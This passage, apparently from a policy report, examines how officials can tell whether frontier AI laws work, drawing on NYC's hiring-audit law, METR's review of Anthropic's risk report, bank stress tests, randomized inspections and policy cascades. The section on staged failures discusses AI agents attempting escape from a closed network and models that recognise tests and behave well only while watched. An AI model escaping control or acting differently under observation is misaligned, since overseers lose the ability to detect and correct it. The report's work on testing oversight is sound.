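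| Safeguards | The precautions stop more dangerous events | Stage failures and count how many the safeguards stop |
| Disasters | Severe failures become rarer | Wait, probably for decades |

Suppose that companies with 90 percent of frontier AI use comply, that complying changes practice at companies with half of that use, and that safeguards let through 40 percent fewer dangerous events where practice changes. The official then learns, without waiting for a disaster, that the law stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18 percent of the dangerous events that would otherwise have got through. If disasters fall in proportion, the rate in the running example drops from 0.05 a year to 0.041, a much smaller drop than the one to 0.025 that a working rule would achieve.

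Good results on the early links prove less, because the safeguards may address the wrong failures, but such results are still evidence that the rule works. If a working rule has an 80 percent chance of visibly changing practice within two years and a useless one has a 30 percent chance, seeing the change gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. In the running example, that is as much evidence as about 39 jurisdiction-years without a disaster.

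### Do companies comply?

New York City has struggled to measure even compliance with its Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

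The 95 percent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An auditor in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) said that many employers consider themselves exempt because a human still takes part in the decision. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

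The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which is unknown. If it covered 5 percent of them, about 92 percent of the covered employers had published an audit, but if it covered half, only about 9 percent had.

The published audits are hard to interpret too. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers treat as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private because publishing them could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

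*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations, where New York City had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and that three-quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted. An official elsewhere relying on the city's count would have thought that nearly every company was complying.

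Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. They cover only a few companies, identified mostly by computing power and revenue, so an official can list them and see which have published a framework. Checking whether the frameworks are accurate is harder.

### Is what they publish true?

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Checking such a statement can take a lot of work, as a case from 2026 shows. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speedup was less than twofold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate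 from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

METR, the research group that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version as less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

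METR found that the public report understated the acceleration, but did not find that it contained a lie. Its readers would have concluded that the company was some way from the threshold, when the company privately thought it might have passed it. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove a violation, because the true figure is so uncertain. METR's separate estimate for October was also about two, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

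A small METR team spent 11 weeks on this work and interviewed about 15 employees. If six developers each made ten claims that needed as much checking, a regulator would need about 13 such teams working all year. It could instead thoroughly check a few claims chosen at random, so that developers would at least risk being caught if they slanted any claim.

Access matters as much as time. METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR's October review of another part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026),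 was even less independent, because it relied only on the company's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. A government inspector with a legal right to the records could protect commercial secrets and still tell legislators whether the public statement was fair.

### Does anyone do anything differently?

Even a complete and truthful set of frameworks would be weak evidence that SB 53 had changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, well before the law. An official who found a framework at every large developer in 2026 would mostly be counting companies that already had one. The law's effect is easier to see at companies that had no framework before, or in precautions that a company added after the law passed and can't otherwise explain.

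Developers could also make their frameworks vaguer. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own framework, so a cautious lawyer may replace "we will pause the test" with "we will consider appropriate measures". An official could compare successive versions and count the firm commitments in each.

A company's documents can differ from what its systems do, even when it doesn't intend to deceive. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August it disclosed that these filters had not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Sending test requests through every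 route into the model, including the ones contractors use, might have revealed the gap in an afternoon, whereas reading the company's safety framework would not have.

Anthropic found and published the gap itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet. That counts in favour of publication duties, because preparing a report can make a company examine its own systems. But officials should be careful about ranking developers by how many faults they disclose.

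A compliance count can also miss changes in practice. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers responded to Local Law 144 by giving up their hiring tools. They have no audits to publish, so in the data they look the same as employers that ignored the law. Whether applicants are better off depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

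### Do the safeguards hold in a staged failure?

Officials can test safeguards by staging failures as often as their budgets allow, instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose outsiders instruct an AI agent to try to escape from a closed copy of a developer's network, 40 times before a new rule and 40 times after it. If the developer's monitoring stops 30 attempts before the rule and 36 after, chance could explain the improvement. With 200 attempts each time, a rise from 150 stopped to 180 would be convincing evidence that the monitoring had improved. Real escapes are too rare to provide a sample that large.

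Bank regulators have used this approach the longest. In a stress test, they specify an imaginary recession and calculate how much capital each bank would have left after it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The government was prepared to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. The test helped calm the panic, partly because the public could see that some banks had failed it.

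European tests went worse. In July 2010, 84 of 91 banks passed, including Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. By November, Ireland needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with one of the better scores, a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the imaginary recession when it needed only 5 percent. Less than three months later, governments had to rescue it. The test measured whether Dexia could absorb losses over two years, but it failed because it ran short of short-term funding, which the test didn't simulate.

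Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the American mortgage market, kept passing their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) argues that the test missed their weakness because the regulator never updated its model as mortgages changed and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The regulator had also published the method in enough detail for the companies to calculate their own scores.

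A pass therefore means that the safeguards can handle the failure someone had thought of when the test was designed. This seriously limits AI tests because new models may fail in new ways within months. A fail is more informative, since a monitoring system that misses half the escapes in a staged test will probably do no better against an agent that nobody is expecting. AI tests also have a problem that bank tests don't, which is that a model that recognizes a test may behave well until it is over. A test in which the model does nothing wrong is therefore less reassuring than one in which outsiders order an agent to misbehave and check whether the safeguards detect it.

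### Comparing companies that get inspected with companies that don't

Tests of each link can show that something improved after a rule took effect, but the improvement might have happened anyway. The best way to find out whether the rule caused it is to choose at random which companies the rule covers first, or which are inspected under it.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected companies with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not selected. The inspected companies later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and their injury costs fell by 26 percent.

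Random selection removed two errors in earlier research, which arose because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces are more dangerous than average, which can make inspections look harmful. They also tend to improve after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so inspections can look helpful.

The researchers measured injuries with workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that companies must keep. Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Inspectors often order companies to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise while real injuries fall. After regulators imposed multimillion-dollar fines for poor record-keeping on a few large factories in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported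 more than doubled. An inspection doesn't change a company's reasons for recording workers' compensation claims.

They also looked for harm to business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no detectable damage to jobs, pay or sales either.

The study covers only companies with a single site in one state, and it can't show how much the possibility of an inspection improves safety elsewhere. Other research has found similar effects, though most of it lacks random selection. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injuries. Despite half a century of research on workplace inspections, the review found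 no studies of whether they prevent occupational diseases, which can take decades to appear.

### Staggered starts and sandboxes

Where a legislature won't accept a lottery, it can phase a rule in. If the rule reaches one group of companies in 2027 and another in 2028, the second group shows during 2027 what would have happened without it. This needs care once everyone has the rule. Suppose that two states each have 100 near misses a year, and that the rule prevents 10 in its first year and 20 in its second:

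| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that adopts in year 1 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| State that adopts in year 2 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, near misses fall by 10 in both states. An analyst who uses the early adopter as a control for the late one will conclude that the rule has no effect, although it works in both. A sound comparison uses only year 1, when the second state does not yet have the rule.

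A regulatory sandbox is a smaller kind of trial, in which a regulator lets selected companies test a product under supervision, often with some protection from fines. The EU's AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 extended the deadline by about a year, so most of the evidence the sandboxes could produce is still to come. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for its pilot in 2025. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act but remain liable for harm to others. The authority writes a report when each company leaves the sandbox.

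Sandboxes are better at showing regulators how a rule works in practice than at measuring whether it makes anyone safer. One of the better studies, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020) by Cornelli and colleagues, used the staggered entry of companies into the UK's fintech sandbox and found that they raised about 15 percent more capital after entering. Investors evidently valued the sandbox, but the study did not measure whether customers were better protected.

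Companies also choose whether to apply to a sandbox, and regulators choose among the applicants. Levine describes how badly this selection can mislead, using a federal programme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. If 100 average companies adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have a lucky couple of years, and only those could join. The members would then have fewer injuries than their industry, and fewer than they had before adopting the methods, all by chance. A sandbox for careful AI companies would produce equally flattering statistics. Frontier developers are also unlikely to be the main users, since sandboxes suit products with a defined purpose, such as screening loan applications, better than general-purpose models.

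### When the whole industry is a handful of companies

California had enough workplaces to compare 409 that were inspected with 409 others. Suppose it had six frontier developers and inspected three, chosen at random. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if inspections had no effect, the inspected developers would have the three best safety records one time in 20. Any other result would be weaker evidence that inspections improve safety.

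Comparing places also fails, because a developer trains a model once and sells it almost everywhere. If SB 53 leads a developer to strengthen its monitoring and near misses fall by 30 percent everywhere, including Texas, a comparison of California with Texas will show no effect. Such comparisons understate a rule's effect most when companies apply one state's rule everywhere.

Some comparisons are still possible. Developers sometimes release a product later in Europe than in America, so an official can compare the two to study rules on releases, though not rules on training or internal testing. An official could also compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, but there may be only one or two developers in each group.

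A more promising approach is to randomize within companies. A large developer runs thousands of internal tests a year. A regulator could require outside monitoring of a random half of the riskier ones, then compare the two halves on how often agents exceed their limits and how quickly staff respond. This would give the regulator hundreds of comparisons instead of six. However, staff who learn from the monitored tests may run the others more carefully too, which would make the monitoring look less useful than it is.

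Governments also have a reason to let others do the experimenting. Suppose that trying out a new AI rule costs a state $10 million in staff and mistakes, and that the results are worth $6 million to each of ten states. The experiment would produce $60 million of value, yet no state would pay for it alone. Callander and Harstad (2015) argue in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that states that do experiment may pick policies that suit only themselves, because other states have less reason to wait for results they can't use. The states then learn less from each other than they could.

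They propose letting states experiment first and then having the central government impose one policy. A state that wants the national rule to resemble its own then has a reason to try a policy that would also appeal to other states. On AI, states have diverged less than the model predicts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Similar rules are easier for companies to comply with, but governments will learn roughly as much from the three as they would from one.

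### Whether Washington should override the states

The order of events in Callander and Harstad's remedy is directly relevant to the debate over federal preemption, where a federal law blocks states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

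Opponents of preemption often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try "novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country. *Trust but Verify* argues similarly that California's experience can inform federal policy. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also want states to pioneer policies while working towards common rules.

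Supporters of preemption can answer that states are poor laboratories for regulating frontier AI. Fifty laws would not give fifty independent results, since developers would mostly follow the strictest one everywhere, and some of the harm from a bad experiment would fall on the rest of the country. This is a good objection to Brandeis's picture, but a much weaker argument for stopping the states before anything replaces their laws. One state's disclosure rule produces documents that every government can read, and a ban on state laws without a federal rule to replace them would leave officials with nothing to test. Officials could learn nearly as much from one federal law as from fifty separate state laws if it copied the best-supported state provisions, required the same evidence from every developer and let states add their own tests.

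### Better scores without better safety

Any measure in this section can stop working once companies know that officials rely on it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test. The cars ran cleanly enough to pass the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them.

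AI companies could do something similar without cheating. Suppose a regulator publishes 200 staged escapes and scores developers on the percentage their monitoring stops. Engineers will use those 200 to improve the monitoring, and a company's score may rise from 75 to 95 percent. If the regulator then runs 200 new escapes that nobody at the company has seen and the monitoring stops only 76 percent, 19 of the 20 points gained came from tuning the monitoring to the published escapes. The regulator has measured the inflation in the score directly and can report the lower figure.

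Secret tests become less useful over time because a company learns something from each one it faces, so the regulator has to keep inventing new ones. It also helps to use figures that companies keep for other reasons, as Levine and his colleagues did with compensation claims. For AI, those might include insurance claims by a developer's customers, or intrusions that victims detect on their own systems. Developers could still neglect risks that no test or outside record covers. If a regulator scores them only on stopping models from escaping, their engineers may spend the year on that instead of on keeping models from helping with biological weapons, and every score the regulator sees will improve.

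## Telling evidence from imitation before copying another government's rule

Copying another government's rule takes much less time and money than staged tests and inspections. It is also tempting when nobody has seen results, because governments must then decide on some other basis and can easily see what others have decided.

### Why copying fills the gap

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. Part of their answer was uncertainty. They predicted that the less clear the link between what an organization does and what it achieves, the more it will model itself on others that seem successful. A ministry that can't show that its AI rule prevents disasters can still defend the rule by pointing out that it resembles a respected one. Critics will find it harder to call the rule reckless or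 naive if California has the same one.

Governments may also imitate while sincerely trying to learn. In *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007), the political scientist Kurt Weyland studied pension and health reform in Latin America and found that officials relied on mental shortcuts. Chile had replaced its state pensions with private accounts in 1981. Officials elsewhere in the region noticed the reform because it was nearby and dramatic, and they took its early success as proof that the success would last. Some then copied Chile's design with few changes because their own discussions had started from it.

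A learner with these biases can be hard to tell from an imitator. Meseguer and Gilardi (2009), in *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?*, point out that learners look to prestigious countries for information, while imitators look to them for status. They also criticize researchers for assuming that every government in a wave of adoptions acted for the same reason, when one may have studied the results and the next may have just copied the first.

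### How a run of adoptions can go wrong

Copying can mislead even governments that reason perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in 1992. An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each actor follows earlier ones and ignores its own evidence.

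Suppose a rule is equally likely to be useful or useless, and governments decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each does its own study, which gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see what earlier governments decided, but not what their studies found.

1. The first government follows its own study.
2. If the second government's study agrees with the first's decision, it does the same. If not, the evidence is balanced and it flips a coin.
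3. If the first two both adopted the rule, the third adopts it whatever its own study found. Even if its study was unfavourable, the odds still favour the rule by 5 to 4. Every later government is in the same position, so all of them adopt it. If the first two both rejected the rule, all the others reject it for the same reason.
4. If the first two disagreed, their studies cancel out and the third government starts afresh.

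Now suppose that the rule is in fact useless. The first government wrongly adopts it one time in three. The second then adopts it too if its own study is wrong (one time in three), or if its study is right but the coin comes down for adoption (another one in three). The chance that both adopt it is therefore 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The chance that both reject it is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and in the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again. This gives

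chance of a wrong cascade = 2/9 ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7

or about 29 percent. A government that trusted only its own study would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. If eleven governments published their studies and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 12 percent of the time.

Twenty adoptions in a row provide no more evidence that a rule is useful than the first two. An official who mistook them for twenty independent studies would put the odds that the rule is useful at over a million to one, when the actual odds are 5 to 2.

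Visible results could correct the mistake. In the running example, one disaster in ten jurisdiction-years would be enough to make the next government with an unfavourable study reject the rule. But a useless rule has a 61 percent chance of going ten jurisdiction-years without a disaster, and such a record would make the cascade slightly stronger. If nobody can see results, and no new evidence comes from elsewhere, the cascade never ends.

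Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile, because a long queue of adopters contains so little information. If one government publishes an unfavourable study, the next government whose own study is also unfavourable will reject the rule. Unlike governments in the model, real ones can also ask each other what their evidence was. Officials should therefore ask earlier adopters for their studies and publish the evidence behind their own decisions.

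### Failures that drop out of sight

The examples a government can copy may also be unrepresentative. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argues that people who learn from others see too few failures, because organizations that fail tend to disappear.

Suppose 100 companies expand aggressively. Sixty of them earn 20 percent, while the other 40 lose 30 percent and close, so the average return is zero. Another 100 expand cautiously, and all survive and earn 8 percent. Someone who studies only the survivors will find that aggressive companies earn 20 percent and cautious ones 8 percent, and will recommend the worse strategy.

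Governments looking for rules to copy may overlook the ones that failed. A legislature may repeal a failed rule or stop paying for its enforcement, and guides for other governments usually list laws that are in force. Research is similarly selective. Meseguer and Gilardi note that scholars have mostly studied policies that spread explosively.

In AI law, the missing cases are mostly bills that never took effect. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. New York's original RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*). Nobody knows whether these stricter bills would have worked. An official who compares only the laws in force sees versions that passed because governors were willing to sign them, not because they had been shown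 to improve safety.

### What another government's adoption is worth

An adoption is evidence for a rule only if the adopter might have decided otherwise had the rule looked useless. The likelihood ratio makes this precise:

| How the adopter decides | Chance of adopting if the rule works | Chance of adopting if it does nothing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for good results | 80% | 20% | 4 |
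| Looks at results, but wants the rule anyway | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Copies a respected neighbour | 80% | 80% | 1 |

These percentages are invented, and officials can rarely measure the real ones, but they can often find out which row an adopter belongs in.

One way to distinguish learning from imitation is to check whether governments choose rules based on how they performed elsewhere. Their response to bad results is especially informative, because a government that has already made up its mind will readily cite good ones. Governments that follow prestigious or nearby countries regardless of results are probably imitating. Proximity alone is weak evidence of imitation, though, because a similar neighbour's experience may be more relevant.

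An official can also compare the texts. In his 1969 study of how policies spread among the American states, Jack Walker describes a 1931 California law that let manufacturers fix retail prices. Twenty states copied it closely, and ten of them also copied two serious typographical errors. Changes to a copied text at least show that someone read it, though they may come from lobbying rather than evidence.

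Finally, the official can ask the adopter to name a result that would have kept it from adopting the rule. For a rule against rare disasters, this would usually be an intermediate outcome. A legislator might say, "We would have voted no if California had learned nothing new from its first year of reports." A legislator who can't name any such result may still have good reasons for the vote, but the vote isn't evidence of how the rule performs.

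### One definition in three states

The definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report, is a good test case because it is identical in all three American frontier AI laws.

| State | When the governor signed | Experience with the definition by then | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 29, 2025 | None | An expert report and legislative hearings |
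| New York | December 19, 2025, with an amendment in March 2026 | None in December, about three months in March | Findings mostly copied from California |
| Illinois | July 6, 2026 | About six months in California | The need to act before a catastrophe |

The dates show that legislators in New York and Illinois could have learned little from the results of California's AI law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act before California's law had taken effect, on condition that the legislature would amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the amendment as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", California's influence on other states' laws. Illinois legislators had slightly more information, but California doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

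The bills had been quite different not long before. In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysts took the differences between bills in California, New York and Michigan as a sign that the debate was unsettled. Even the threshold for a catastrophe changed. An analysis for the California Assembly that month describes a version of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 deaths, and Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives New York's original threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Both states eventually set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. There had been no AI disaster of either size, so the number can't have come from experience.

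Besides the definition, New York copied language from California's findings, which end with the intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part" on developers taking care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same sentence with "and" in place of "but". California's legislators also wrote that incident reports help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which in New York's version is only "monitor effectively". The omission may be a drafting slip, since New York presumably also wants to respond to incidents.

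Both later states adapted other parts of the law. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, lists New York's shorter deadline, registration scheme for large developers, higher fines for repeat violations and power for regulators to write further rules. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developer fees will fund a new enforcement office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two. Its main addition is the annual audit. Drafters in both states evidently read California's law closely, so they probably kept the definition on purpose.

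Their purpose seems to have been agreement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it, then compromised with the bill's sponsor. She gave no public explanation, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think California's approach probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) says the three laws look like an "intentionally coordinated set". According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI had opposed similar earlier efforts but endorsed the Illinois bill, calling it a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a national standard.

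Legislators cited evidence about the danger, not about the definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the law, includes a finding that the expert report and hearings reflect advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that went between the chambers, contains no findings. Its Senate sponsor spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*). That is a good reason to legislate early, but it would support almost any definition. Legislators did not say in any of these statements what result would have changed their minds.

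The three adoptions also don't strengthen the main argument for the laws' overall approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is plausible, but it was just as plausible before any state had tried transparency.

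Ten days after the Illinois governor signed the state's bill, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that, Arnold and Llerena argued, all three laws may fail to cover. New York's original bill had broader reporting duties, which included incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If New York had kept that clause, officials could have compared how two definitions handled the same kind of event.

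The break-in also allows a better test of whether legislators learn, because they now have a result to respond to. California's agencies have already recommended wider reporting. New York's regulators can write rules without waiting for the legislature, although they may not be able to widen a definition in the statute. New York and Illinois will have learned something if they revise their definitions and explain how the break-in informed the changes, but if they wait for California and copy its new wording, their agreement will again add little evidence.

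### How a provisional number spread

Governments also need to decide which models to regulate. Most have used compute, the total number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. The numbers have travelled further than the incident definition:

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | A stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own criteria |
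| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | To cover the most advanced models of the time |
| California, New York and Illinois, 2025–26 | 10^26 | To cover frontier models and spare smaller companies |
| South Korea's draft decree, 2025 | 10^26 | The American standard and advances in technology |

President Joe Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". No publicly known model had exceeded that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same phrase appears in all three state laws. SB 1047 had used the number too. The states adopted what had been a stopgap in the federal order without anyone having seen whether it picked out the dangerous models.

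The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. When negotiators agreed on the Act, the European Commission explained that this would capture the most advanced models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. That was evidence about which models the rule would cover, but not about which ones would cause harm. The Commission can change the threshold, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that it can also designate models below it as risky because of what they can do.

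Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a draft decree that applied safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. An explanation of the decree cites overseas trends, with the American threshold as its example. The federal order had been revoked by then, so that threshold came from either a revoked order or the law of one state. It's unclear whether the threshold survived in the final decree. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the government would finalize the decree largely as drafted, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the signed version leaves out the drafted safety provisions.

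An official who counted the federal order, three states and South Korea as five endorsements of 10^26 would be making the cascade mistake. California's review of the number could also become circular. The state's Department of Technology must review the threshold by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, taking account of thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a standards body adopts 10^26 because several governments use it, California could then cite that standard as a reason to keep the number.

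A threshold is easier to test than most safety rules because officials don't have to wait for a disaster. Regulators could record the training compute of every model involved in a serious near miss, and announce in advance that they will lower the threshold if more than a fifth of these events involve models below it. California's legislature already acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. However, the test would need reports about models below the threshold, which California only encourages developers to file.

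### Similar rules with different force

Outside the United States and China, governments have copied the topics of AI regulation more than its binding requirements. In an August 2026 survey, Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to have their models evaluated.

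DiMaggio and Powell would probably have expected this, because a strategy document that covers every approved topic makes a government look responsible and requires little of it. Definitions of general-purpose AI show a similar pattern. They appear mostly in strategies and guidance, while three-quarters of the binding instruments never define the term.

A more charitable explanation is that these governments are being cautious. They host no frontier developer, so they may see little point in imposing duties they can't easily enforce, and voluntary guidance is a reasonable way to start while evidence is scarce. The survey doesn't show whether they were cautious or imitating others, because it records what governments adopted but not why. To find out, someone would have to read the debates behind each provision.

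Even the survey by Schwab and colleagues borrows California's compute threshold to decide which countries in its sample host a frontier developer. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below it. The researchers needed a cutoff and explain their choice, but it shows how easily people can come to treat a number as a fact about the world once a respected government has used it.

### When regulators copied each other and then learned

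European regulators copied each other in suspending AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021, but data soon showed which of them had valid concerns. Denmark suspended the vaccine on March 11 after reports of blood clots, and Norway and Iceland did the same that day. Ireland and the Netherlands followed on March 14, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain on March 15. As with the groundings of the 737 MAX two years earlier, each decision made it harder for the remaining regulators to hold out. The head of Italy's medicines agency said publicly that Italy's suspension was a political choice, made because Germany, France and other countries had stopped using the vaccine.

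Some of this was a response to evidence rather than imitation. Germany's vaccine regulator had reports of a rare clot in the veins of the brain in seven people among 1.6 million vaccinated, when it expected about one. Under the Poisson formula, seven or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 12,000 times. Publicity can prompt doctors to report more clots, so that figure overstates the certainty, but the reports were still real evidence. The countries that followed Germany within hours added much less evidence.

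The European Medicines Agency concluded on March 18 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and several countries resumed vaccination the next day. By the end of March, the UK had recorded 79 cases of clots with low platelet counts after about 20 million doses, or about four per million. A clinical trial of 20,000 people would have been too small to detect a harm that rare. Regulators could measure it because millions of people had received the vaccine within weeks, the clots usually appeared soon after the injection, doctors could report them, and researchers knew roughly how common such clots were without the vaccine.

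Policies then diverged. France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, Germany mostly to those over 60, and Sweden to those over 65. The UK offered an alternative to people under 30, and later to those under 40. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines available, stopped using the vaccine.

Age mattered because it changed both the risk and the benefit. Researchers at Cambridge estimated the vaccine's effects over 16 weeks when few people were infected. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 intensive care admissions and cause 1.1 serious clots. Among the same number of people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. These estimates justified treating age groups differently but didn't determine the exact cutoff. Countries' choices of 55, 60 or 65 probably also reflected how cautious they were and their supply of other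 vaccines.

The imitation still did harm. In a YouGov poll soon after the suspensions, majorities in France, Germany and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe, although the virus was far more dangerous than the vaccine for most older people.

Governments could suspend a frontier AI model or copy a rule as quickly as vaccine regulators acted, but they lack the kind of data that let those regulators correct themselves. Without it, ten governments that made the same mistake within a week might all still be making it a decade later.

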